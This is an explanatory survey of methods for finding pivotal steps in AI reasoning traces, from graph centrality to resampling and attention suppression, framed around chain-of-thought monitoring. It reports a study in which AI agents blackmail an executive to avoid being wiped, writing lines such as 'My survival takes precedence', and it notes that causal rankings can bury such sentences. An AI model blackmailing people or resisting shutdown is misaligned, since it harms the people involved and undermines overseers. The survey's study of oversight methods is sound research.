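# Graph centrality methods for locating pivotal steps in AI reasoning traces

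## Reasoning traces as graphs, and the question for oversight

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Each step usually builds on only some of the earlier ones, so one can draw a trace as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to the later steps that use it. Graph centrality methods score each point or arrow by its position in the graph. Researchers developed most of these methods for other kinds of data, mainly social networks and citations between scientific papers.

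A long reasoning trace has more steps than an overseer can check carefully. A good centrality score might find the pivotal ones. "Pivotal" has several senses, but here it roughly describes steps whose error or replacement would affect the answer. It is far from obvious that a step's position in the graph is enough to identify them.

### Why overseers read traces

Models write out their reasoning mainly because it improves their performance. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that this also lets another model read the reasoning. In chain-of-thought monitoring, one language model inspects another's reasoning and flags what it finds. People also read traces, but more slowly.

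Some of these readers are looking for misbehaviour. Before working around a restriction, an agent may write its plan in the trace, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the trace as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Other readers are looking for mistakes in the reasoning, and the final answer is a poor guide to those. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, found that correct answers often come with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems. Overseers also often lack a known right answer to check against, so they have to rely mostly on the trace.

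*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) claims only that traces "may help" human experts or automated monitors evaluate more than the final answer. This caution is fair because a written trace need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. Both problems affect any score based on the written steps.

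### Why they have to choose

Reasoning traces often span thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, set a limit of 16,000 tokens when they ran three small open-weight models on graduate-level science questions. The number of steps in a trace depends on how it is divided. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) starts a new step at every blank line, whereas Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, treat each sentence as a step and built their diagnostic tool for traces of dozens to over a hundred steps.

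Before building it, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine people with long experience of reasoning models. Each read a trace containing errors and tried to follow the reasoning, find the wrong steps and work out their causes. Several found the trace too long and repetitive, and four said they could not connect premises to conclusions. They also differed about where to look. One began with the model's plan, another went to the key assumptions and results, and another searched the repetitive stretches for errors. The sample is small, but if experienced users have no common rule for choosing steps, newcomers presumably don't either.

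Picking steps at random would waste much of the effort. Banfi and colleagues measured how much of a trace is surplus. They first collapsed steps that repeat one another, which they count as useful exploration or verification, and this shortened the traces by 6.6% on average. They then looked for a near-minimal route through the remaining steps that respected the dependencies between them and left out those that a judge model, GPT-5 Mini, had marked as removable. This removed a further 49.0% of the original steps. In the longest third of traces, the two figures were 19.2% and 72.6%. The three models tested had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had the least waste at the second stage (35.5%), so frontier models may well do better.

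Automated overseers also examine some material more closely than the rest. In March, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described a system in which one model reviewed finished agent sessions, including their reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. By August, OpenAI had moved to a staged system, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to investigators that use more compute and examine the available reasoning. The company put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it was monitoring. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers backed by human responders.

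Those layers select which activity gets a close look. A centrality score would narrow the selection further, to particular steps within a single trace. A language model can read a hundred steps in moments, so there is mostly no need to select steps for reading alone, but checking them takes more work. The tool that Chen and colleagues built searches the web for evidence on factual claims, translates logical steps into formulae for a solver, and still leaves doubtful cases to a person.

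### Nodes, edges and paths

A directed graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, each pointing from one node to another. In a dependency graph, the nodes are the steps of a trace, and an edge runs from a premise to a step that uses it. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) defines an edge from step *i* to step *j* to mean that answering *j* requires the answer from *i*. Researchers usually have a language model find the edges, with instructions like those in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), where a step depends on another if it uses that step's conclusion as a premise.

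A path is a sequence of nodes in which each has an edge to the next, and its length is the number of edges along it. A directed graph is acyclic, making it a directed acyclic graph or DAG, if no path leads back to the node where it began. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) explains that trace graphs are DAGs because a model generates its text in order, so each step can use only the prompt and the steps before it. A cycle would require some step to depend on a later one. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) observes that the order of writing is therefore a topological order, meaning one in which every edge points forward. However, merging steps can introduce cycles. Banfi and colleagues combine steps that repeat one another into a single node. If step 6 uses step 3, and step 7 then uses step 6 and restates step 3, the node combining steps 3 and 7 both feeds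 step 6 and depends on it.

A source is a node with no incoming edges, and a sink is a node with no outgoing ones. In a tidy trace graph, the problem is the only source and the answer is the only sink. A node is downstream of a step if a path leads to it from that step, and an error in the step can spread to any downstream node. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* makes the stronger claim that errors propagate to all downstream nodes, but Banfi and colleagues found some traces in which the model started with a wrong line of reasoning and corrected itself near the end.

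A centrality is any score that ranks nodes or edges by their position in the graph. The simplest is degree, the number of edges that touch a node. Once the edges are in place, the wording of the steps does not affect the score.

### The analogy with citation networks

Several of the scores that suit a DAG come from the study of citations. Papers build on earlier papers much as steps in a trace build on earlier steps. Citation networks are also almost acyclic, because papers mostly cite work that already exists, though two papers sometimes cite each other. Batagelj's *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* traces the field to a 1964 study in which Eugene Garfield and colleagues compared Isaac Asimov's history of DNA research with the citation links between the events it describes, and found a high degree of agreement. Similarly, the hope for traces is that the pattern of links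 alone will identify the steps an expert would choose after reading the content.

The edges here run from premise to use, so that they follow the argument towards the answer, whereas a citation points back from the new paper to the old one. Batagelj also draws citation networks from cited to citing work, and calls the choice a matter of "taste", because reversing every edge of an acyclic network leaves it acyclic. The choice does not affect the result for most of the path counts in that paper. It does affect PageRank, which passes score along the edges, so the direction needs settling in advance.

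Batagelj has to add an artificial source and sink because a citation network can have many starting papers and many end points. A trace already has one of each, which makes it simpler in that respect. The analogy is weaker in other ways. A citation can be a courtesy, and removing it seldom undermines the citing paper, whereas an edge in a dependency graph should mark something the step needs. A literature also has no single conclusion that is right or wrong. Finally, a step can greatly influence what follows and still be the least likely in the trace to be wrong, as when a model begins by copying out the problem correctly and every later step depends on that copy.

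### The van-hire trace

The example has only ten nodes, so readers can work out each score by hand and see why a score fails. An example this small can't show that a score works on real traces.

Someone wants to hire a van for three days at 40 a day, plus 12 per booking for insurance. They will drive 50 km to their destination and 50 km back. The van uses 10 litres of fuel per 100 km, fuel costs 2 a litre, and the hire firm estimates fuel at 0.20 per km. The correct total is 152. The table shows two versions of a reasoning trace that reaches the wrong total.

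| Node | Step | Uses | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | The problem | – | – | – |
| S1 | Rental, 3 days at 40 | P | 120 | 120 |
| S2 | Insurance | P | 36 (wrong) | 12 |
| S3 | Distance to drive | P | 100 km | 50 km (wrong) |
| S4 | Fuel needed | S3 | 10 litres | 5 litres |
| S5 | Cost of that fuel | S4 | 20 | 10 |
| S6 | Check at 0.20 per km | S3 | 20 | 10 |
| S7 | Fuel cost, the same either way | S5, S6 | 20 | 10 |
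| S8 | Total | S1, S2, S7 | 176 | 142 |
| A | The answer | S8 | 176 | 142 |

The graph has twelve edges. P points to S1, S2 and S3; S3 to S4 and S6; S4 to S5; S5 and S6 to S7; S1, S2 and S7 to S8; and S8 to A. S4, S5 and S6 also use a figure from the problem, but the graph omits the edges from P to these steps. This follows Batagelj's convention, in which the source has edges only to nodes that would otherwise have no incoming edge.

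In the first version, the model misreads the insurance in S2 as 12 per day and arrives at 36. Every other step is correct given its inputs, including the addition in S8. S6 only calculates the fuel cost a second way. If S6 is deleted, S5 still supplies the 20 and the answer stays at 176. An overseer with time to check only one of S2 and S6 should check S2, so the test for any score is whether it ranks S2 above S6.

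This is harder than it looks because S2 and S6 each have one edge coming in and one going out. They differ because S8 needs all three of its inputs, while either of S7's two inputs is enough, and ordinary edges don't show this difference. A reader who searched the repetitive parts, as one respondent did in the survey by Chen and colleagues, would go straight to the fuel calculation, which has no error in this version.

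In the second version, the model gets the insurance right but omits the return trip in S3 and continues with 50 km. The check in S6 starts from the same wrong distance, so it also gives a fuel figure of 10 and doesn't catch the mistake. Centrality scores should suit this case, since S3 is the only step that two later steps use, and its error affects the whole fuel calculation and the answer. A score passes this test if it ranks S3 above S6.

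Both versions have the same graph. A score that depends only on the graph therefore gives them the same ranking, and it cannot be used to determine which error is present or whether there is one. At most, it can direct an overseer to places where an error would do damage. The number of downstream steps is only a rough guide to that damage. The error in S3, which has six nodes downstream, shifts the total by 10, while the error in S2, which has two, shifts it by 24.

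S8 has the highest degree, with four edges. P, S3 and S7 have three each; S1, S2, S4, S5 and S6 have two each; and A has one. Degree therefore passes the second test, because S3 ranks above S6, but fails the first, because S2 and S6 tie.

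## What makes a step pivotal

An overseer who asks for the pivotal steps of a trace may want any of four things. In the causal sense, a step is pivotal if changing it would change the answer. In the logical sense, it is pivotal if the justification fails without it. The overseer may also want the steps most likely to be wrong (the risk sense) or those that show what the model is trying to do (the informative sense). The four senses often pick out the same steps, so it is easy to measure one and report another, but they pick out different steps even in the van-hire trace.

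### The four senses in the van-hire trace

In the first version of the trace, correcting the insurance in S2 changes the answer from 176 to 152, so S2 matters causally. It also matters logically, because the total cannot be justified without an insurance figure. S2 is also risky, because a charge per booking is easy to misread when every other hire charge is per day.

S1, the rental of 120, is just as necessary to the justification, but it carries little risk because hardly any model gets 3 × 40 wrong. Its causal effect depends on what replaces it. Replacing it with 130 will change the answer, but if the model rewrites the step, it will almost certainly write 120 again and the answer will stay the same. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) describes the same situation for a model working through a true-or-false expression. Each subexpression is logically necessary,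 but a strong model reaches the right answer every time it restarts, whatever the starting point, so no single step improves its chances.

S6, the second fuel estimate, is almost the opposite. A model could easily misplace a decimal point there, but the justification doesn't depend on it. A wrong figure in S6 could still have an effect if the model noticed that its two fuel costs disagreed and rechecked its work, but the graph doesn't show whether it would.

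None of the ten nodes reveals much about the model's aims. But suppose the model had added "Nobody will check the insurance" after S2, and no later step used this remark. An overseer looking for misbehaviour would want to see it before anything else in the trace. The answer would probably be 176 with or without it, and it would score zero on any measure that counts paths to the answer, because no path would lead from it to the answer.

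For someone looking for mistakes, a step's importance is roughly the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the damage the error would cause. A graph score can at most help estimate the damage, and most research on damage uses the causal sense of "pivotal".

### Measuring causal importance by resampling

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, define a measure called counterfactual importance. For a sentence Sᵢ, the procedure is as follows.

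1. Cut the trace just before Sᵢ and let the model continue to a final answer, 100 times. Each continuation, or rollout, begins with a replacement sentence Tᵢ.
2. Discard the rollouts in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and a rollout stays only if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below 0.8, the median for such pairs in the dataset.
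3. Cut the trace just after Sᵢ and generate another 100 rollouts, all of which therefore contain the original sentence.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

Writing A′ for the answers without the sentence and A for the answers with it, the formula is

importance(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another: KL[p ‖ q] is the sum over all answers a of p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero when the distributions match.

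Some invented figures show how this works for S2. Suppose that 40 of the 100 rollouts from just before S2 repeat the misreading, while 60 charge the insurance once. Of those 60, 57 end at 152 and three at 176. With S2 left in place, 90 of 100 rollouts end at 176, and in the other ten the model corrects the mistake and reaches 152. The importance of S2 is then 0.95 ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90), or about 1.99. Including the 40 repeats, split 90:10 between 176 and 152, would lower the score to 0.78, because they still contain the misreading that the comparison is meant to remove.

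For S1, the filter would keep perhaps one rollout in 100, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain. An embedding model might also rate "insurance comes to 36" and "insurance comes to 12" as near-identical, and the filter would then discard the rollouts that matter. This seems a real worry in arithmetic, where one wrong character can be the whole error.

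Du and colleagues object to the KL divergence itself, because it registers any shift in probability among the answers, even between irrelevant ones, and doesn't show whether a particular answer became more or less likely. They use advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. It is the probability of reaching a chosen answer just after the step, minus the probability just before it. In the invented figures, S2 raises the chance of ending at 176 from 39% to 90%. Its advantage is +0.51 for 176, the answer the model gave, and −0.51 for the correct answer.

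An older test that needs less compute cuts the trace after each sentence and forces an immediate answer by appending words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". This measures how much of the answer the model can already produce at that point. In the second version of the van-hire trace, the fatal error is the 50 km in S3. A model that can't do the remaining sums without writing them out would have to guess the total after S3, whichever distance S3 gave. S3 would therefore look unimportant, and the credit would go to whichever later step produced a usable figure. When Bogdan and colleagues tried forced answers, sentences doing active computation scored highest, as this example would suggest. Resampling lets the model finish its work, so a sentence that starts a calculation gets credit for the result.

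### What Thought Anchors found

The main experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and chose ten hard ones that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. (If a model always succeeds, no sentence can make much difference.) They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The analysis stopped in each trace once more than 98% of rollouts agreed on the answer.

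GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Active computation was the largest, with 32.7% of sentences, but it had low counterfactual importance, as did fact recall. Plan generation, which sets out what to do next, and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, scored high. The same pattern appeared in R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems. These results cover only two small models and ten mathematics problems, but Du and colleagues, using different models and a different measure, also found uncertainty management among the categories most often consequential in correct responses.

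One example of a high-scoring sentence comes from a trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, overlooking the leading zero in the first digit, and its expected accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal and counting from there. Expected accuracy jumps, and the model eventually reaches the correct answer, 19. The paper prints five replacements for sentence 13, three of which led to wrong answers.

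Sentence 13 is causally pivotal but not logically necessary, since it states no fact or result and a written proof that the answer is 19 could leave it out. Bogdan and Macar write in an Alignment Forum summary that an intuitive reading of a transcript will often miss such sentences. A dependency graph might also miss them, depending on its rule for drawing edges. *Thought Anchors* instructed GPT-4o to count a calculation as depending on the plan behind it. Under a stricter rule that draws edges only from conclusions to the steps that use them as premises, sentence 13 would have no outgoing edges.

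#### Receiver heads

The second method examines the model's internal attention patterns. Language models contain many attention heads, components that control how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the token-level weights into a sentence-by-sentence matrix, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread their attention widely, while others concentrated it on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call the second kind receiver heads.

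These heads were fairly consistent. The concentration of a head's attention in one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its concentration in the other half, and the 16 most concentrated heads tended to attend to the same sentences (a mean correlation of 0.60, against 0.45 for heads chosen at random). Sentences involving planning, uncertainty management and self-checking received the most attention. Disabling 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of the total, cut accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, whereas disabling 512 other heads, matched by layer, cut it to 37.3%. Disabling 256 heads of either kind had a much smaller effect. A sentence's position also affects its score, because later sentences share attention with more earlier ones, and the analysis corrected for this only minimally.

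#### Attention suppression, and the graph it yields

The researchers measured which sentences affect which, because neither final-answer importance nor total attention received shows this. They blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and ran the model over the rest of the existing trace. At each later token they computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block, then averaged the logarithms of these values over the tokens in each later sentence. This gives a number for every pair of sentences that measures how much sentence *j* depends directly on sentence *i*.

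These numbers are the edge weights of a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are sentences. The graph is far denser than the ones annotators draw. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, nearly all with some effect, so a readable graph needs a cut-off. In the base-16 trace, the strongest links made sense. Two of them started at the decision to recheck the answer (sentence 12). One led to the statement of the conflicting result (sentence 43) and the other to the explanation of why 20 was wrong (sentence 66).

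Resampling can also produce a sentence-to-sentence graph. Each edge weight is the probability that something like the later sentence appears when the earlier one is present, minus the probability when a different sentence replaces the earlier one. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, a planning sentence raised the chance of a particular follow-up by 0.39, while a summary of results lowered the chance of a later recheck by 0.22. Ordinary dependency graphs don't have negative edges like the second one. The resampling weights also include indirect effects through intervening sentences, whereas suppression aims to isolate direct effects.

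The methods agree with one another only weakly.

| Comparison in *Thought Anchors* | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampled effect on later sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Suppression and resampling, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression effect on later sentences | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

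Suppression and resampling correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, and receiver heads and resampling did so in 18. Bogdan and colleagues call the suppression figures substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. But with a correlation of 0.2, a sentence's rank under one method is a poor guide to its rank under another. All four figures concern effects on later sentences, so they are not direct evidence that attention can be used to find the sentences that change the answer.

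Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a similar matrix by deleting each sentence and measuring how much less probable the later ones became. To evaluate a ranking, they removed its top sentences and measured how far the later sentence's probability fell. Across four models and five datasets, their method almost always did better than suppression. Both did far better than asking a language model to rank the earlier sentences by importance. On grade-school mathematics, deletion beat these prompted rankings by 70–165%. This matters for dependency graphs because an annotator who draws edges from the text is doing much the same task as the prompted model.

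### Steps that the model writes again

Removing a sentence may achieve little if the model makes the same point two sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling repeatedly. Whenever the content reappears, they cut the trace there and try again, and the number of rounds needed to get rid of it is the sentence's resilience. They then compute a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, using only rollouts in which the content never returns:

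importance++(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

In the test scenario, an AI agent at a fictional company reads emails revealing that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The test used 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four models, with 100 rollouts per sentence. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These disappeared after roughly one to four rounds and had negligible importance, at about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. The original measure had given all the categories about the same score.

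A sentence about survival is highly informative to a monitor, and anyone reading the trace should stop to examine it, but it had almost no causal effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that such sentences are mostly rationalisations, though they present this as a null result and do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a part inside the model. Either way, an overseer who ranked steps by causal importance alone would have put some of the most alarming sentences near the bottom.

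The same paper has evidence on whether to type in a replacement or let the model write one, a question raised by S1. The researchers inserted sentences into the blackmail traces that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had itself produced at that point. The model's own sentences also changed the final decision far more. Tests that use artificial edits may therefore understate how much a step matters.

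Sometimes no single step is pivotal. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a misleading hint had swayed the model, and for each they chose a trace that never mentioned the hint. They pasted successively longer openings of these traces into a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers mostly rose gradually as the openings grew, with no jump at any one sentence. (Hidden influences of this kind are a problem of faithfulness, which tests such as activation patching approach from inside the model.)

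### How rare pivotal steps are

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they could be 95% confident that it moved the probability of the model's final answer by more than 0.1. With 50 rollouts per step, only about 2% of steps qualified in mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its extended thinking mode switched off, and fewer qualified with it on. Easy problems often had none. The rarity of consequential steps is encouraging for the idea of inspecting only a few, but it also makes them hard to find. Two steps in one geometry trace began with the possibility that the model had made an error. One had no effect, while the other led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

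Language models asked to pick out the consequential steps from the text did poorly. Models trained for the task did much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer, reaching about half of the best score that noise in the data allows. On traces that ended in a right answer, they reached only 10–20% of the best possible score. A trace that reaches the right answer may have one real turning point, and the wording seems to give little sign of where it is.

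In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used a test closer to the logical sense, deleting steps one after another for as long as the model could still reach the correct answer. They started with the shortest opening stretch that was enough for the answer and reduced it to between 18% and 31% of its steps, depending on the model and dataset. Deleting in random order worked nearly as well and occasionally better, which suggests that many traces contain several different sets of steps that are each enough to reach the answer, as the van-hire trace does with S5 and S6. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also reports substantial redundancy, based on corrupting steps and letting the model continue, but its experiment covered only ten questions.

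Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, is sceptical of apparent breakthroughs. Researchers often cap the length of each rollout, so success may rise after a step only because the remaining work now fits under the cap. Bulut compared continuing a trace with starting afresh on the same total number of tokens, using two small models and 89 problems. The existing steps provided something that fresh attempts could not in only one of the 178 model-problem pairs. The steps were still useful, mostly because they saved computation, and continuing from them beat restarting in all nine cases with an exactly matched budget. Small samples can also make a step look like a breakthrough. With four rollouts, as in Bulut's initial tests, a point with a true success rate of 50% will show a rate of 75% or more almost a third of the time.

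### Forking tokens

A turning point can be smaller than a sentence. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers at every token, trying each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. When asked to identify an actress born on a certain date, the model was most likely to give the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until it wrote the name "Mia", after which nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. In a word problem, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. The researchers detected at least one abrupt change in 27% of answers to grade-school mathematics problems and 63% of answers in a task about joining the last letters of names, but none in a coin-flip task. A graph whose nodes are whole steps can't represent a fork within a step, and an overseer who reads the step will probably see nothing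 odd.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It takes almost no extra computation to measure during generation, but it is an unreliable guide to pivotal steps because high entropy often reflects only a choice of wording. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served planning, and *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model splitting its probability between "company" and "company's".

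Entropy over final answers has a different weakness. Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, point out that entropy can stay the same when a model switches its favoured answer, for example from 12 to 18. Detecting the switch requires the full distribution of answers, and therefore resampling.

### What resampling costs

If a trace has *n* sentences and each gets *R* rollouts that are on average half as long as the trace, resampling generates about *nR*/2 times as many tokens as the trace contains. (The comparison doesn't need a second set of rollouts, because those that start just before one sentence also serve as the rollouts that keep the previous sentence.) The average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so with 100 rollouts per sentence, analysing it takes about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times the original.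 Stopping once the answers converge would reduce that somewhat. The total grows with the square of the trace's length, because twice as many sentences means twice as many starting points and rollouts twice as long. Du and colleagues used only 50 rollouts per step, but with thinking mode on, their traces ran from hundreds of steps to over a thousand, and they had to leave out those above 600.

Bigelow and colleagues estimate that their token-level analysis cost about $2 per answer with GPT-3.5, and about $500 for the whole study. Researchers can afford that, but it is far too expensive for routine oversight of millions of traces. Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the computation it requires, and they consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to real-time monitoring.

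Resampling at every tenth sentence instead of every sentence takes a tenth of the compute, but leaves ten candidates for each jump. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a short probe at selected points, and the compute it needs relative to full rollouts approaches zero as traces get longer. However, a quick probe is close to a forced answer and probably also misses steps whose effects come later. The deletion method of Wei and colleagues needs about one pass of the model per sentence and generates no new text, and receiver-head scores need no extra pass. Nikankin and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations. It separated important from removable steps at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for a language model judging from the text and 50% for guessing.

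All of these need access to the model that wrote the trace, and several need its internals. A graph score needs only the text, one reading by an annotator and a fraction of a second of computation. This is the main argument for graph scores, and it would be a good one even if the scores were only moderately accurate. Bogdan and Macar suggest using resampling as ground truth for developing faster methods, which would mean resampling a subset of traces and checking whether the faster method picks out the same steps. The standard to beat is not high, because the internal measures in *Thought Anchors* correlate with resampling at only about 0.2.

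## Turning a trace into a graph, and how far the graph can be trusted

Every centrality score is computed from a graph, but a model produces text. To turn the text into a graph, researchers have to divide it into steps, merge steps that repeat each other and decide which steps use which. The table for the van-hire trace came with these choices already made. For real traces, researchers make them differently, which can change a step's rank.

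### Splitting the text into steps

Xiong and colleagues first split each trace at blank lines. This breaks long traces into many fragments that make little sense alone, so the researchers use a language model to group neighbouring fragments into steps. Because the groupings vary between attempts, they collect several and keep the one whose steps are most coherent, most distinct from their neighbours and closest to a typical length.

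Banfi and colleagues cut the text at words such as "Wait", "So" and "However", which tend to open a new thought, and join any piece shorter than 100 characters to the next one. They compared the result with GPT-5 Mini's segmentation of 545 traces, which averaged 62 steps. About 91.5% of the steps matched, and nearly all the rest needed further splitting. The word list has to suit the model, because models differ in their phrasing. Banfi and colleagues also tried several algorithms for finding the boundaries with embeddings, but abandoned them because the embeddings often tracked sentence length and stock phrases more than the content of the reasoning.

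*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits even a single sentence into separate steps if its clauses do different jobs, for example when a model states a result and adds that it should double-check. Under this rule, QwQ-32B's traces on competition mathematics averaged 456 steps. The graphs were still sparse, averaging between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming edges per step across five models and three datasets.

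The choice of unit can change a score even when the reasoning is the same. If the model in the van-hire trace had combined S4 and S5 into one step, the main fuel calculation would be as short as the check in S6, and a score based on path lengths would treat the two alike. If it had added up the total in two stages (156 for rental and insurance, then 176 with fuel), S8 would become two nodes with three edges each and would no longer have the highest degree in the graph.

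### Merging restatements

Models often repeat themselves. If each repetition has its own node in the graph, the later steps that rely on a result are split among its copies, and one result that five steps use can look like five minor results. Banfi and colleagues therefore label some pairs of steps as repetitions and merge each group of steps that these labels connect. About 10.8% of nodes belonged to such a group.

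Merging by connection can put dissimilar steps in the same node. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are merged, even if A and C have little in common. *Global CoT Analysis*, which clusters sentences from many traces, reports that in an early version of its method, long chains of similar sentences collapsed into a single incoherent cluster. The fix was to admit a sentence only if it resembled every sentence already in the cluster. It is hard to tell how much the problem affects the graphs of Banfi and colleagues, because only two of the 95 pairs of steps their annotators checked were repetitions. Repetition is most common in long traces, which were too costly to annotate.

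Lee and colleagues keep the restatement in the graph and draw an edge to it from the earliest version. They also link later steps that use the result to that earliest version, so all its uses appear in one place. They use a separate label, "support", for a step that reaches the same conclusion independently, as S6 does. A cruder rule that merges all steps with the same conclusion would combine S5, S6 and S7, since all three give the fuel as 20, and the graph would no longer show the check.

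### Asking a language model for the edges

Researchers who use a language model to find the edges differ in how much of the graph they request at once. Banfi and colleagues prompt a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each pair of steps to get a type of relation and a strength from 0 to 10. A trace of *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,891 for 62 steps, and annotating an average trace took 2.28 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Lee and colleagues request all the premises of one step at a time. Xiong and colleagues request the whole graph, repeat the request until the proportion of each answer stabilizes, and typically draw a supporting edge if the proportion of "supports" exceeds that of "contradicts" by at least 0.4.

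*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* prints its prompts in full. The simplest one amounts to this:

- You have a question, some numbered source paragraphs and a fixed set of steps with their answers. Return only the edges, and an order in which someone could carry out the steps.
- Draw an edge from one step to another if the later step needs the earlier one's answer.
- Include immediate dependencies only. If a step reaches the final answer solely through some other step, do not connect it to the final answer directly.
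- Attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each edge, and omit any edge below 0.5.
- Make no cycles. Give the final answer no outgoing edges, and make sure that a path leads to it from every other step.

The last instruction suits questions in which every step is necessary, but reasoning traces also contain abandoned attempts. In the graphs that Lee and colleagues built from reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. An annotator who followed the instruction would have to invent connections for these steps, and counting paths to the answer would then inflate the scores of abandoned steps.

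*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* uses a stricter rule, under which removing any one of a step's listed premises must mean that the step no longer follows. Either S5 or S6 is enough for S7, so the annotator has to leave one of them out, and the rule allows either choice. If the annotator leaves out S6, no later step depends on the check, and even degree correctly ranks S2 above S6. Leaving out S5 instead makes S6 look like the only source of the fuel cost.

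#### Whether annotators agree

People can agree closely on edges. In the study by Lee and colleagues, two people independently annotated each of 31 traces and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Conditions favoured agreement, since the annotators belonged to the research team and worked from the same segmentation.

The best language model they tried, Gemini-3-Pro, reached an F1 of only 0.646 against the human graphs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's edges that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct edges that the model found). An edge counted as correct only if it also had the right label out of 14, so the model was presumably better at finding the links alone. When the researchers corrected 30 machine-made graphs instead of drawing their own, the F1 was 0.869. People may keep an edge that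 seems defensible even if they would not have drawn it themselves.

Two models can draw different graphs from the same trace, even when nearly all the edges in one of the graphs are correct. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026), GPT-5.4 turned traces of medical diagnosis into graphs, and a check of 1,783 edges found 98.4% of them correct. But when Claude Opus 4.7 drew graphs for 20 of the same traces, the average similarity between the two models' graphs was only 0.593. Models can even disagree on the number of steps. In *Beyond Context Length* (2026), a Gemini and a GPT model drew reasoning graphs for 6,550 long-context problems and agreed on the number of steps in 46.7% of them.

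High precision is therefore not enough for centrality. A ranking isn't much use if it depends on which of two competent annotators drew the edges. The obvious safeguard is to run both and check whether the same steps rank highest. Checking that each annotator returns a valid acyclic graph is easier, but as *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) points out, that only tests whether the annotator followed the format.

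### Entailment classifiers and attention

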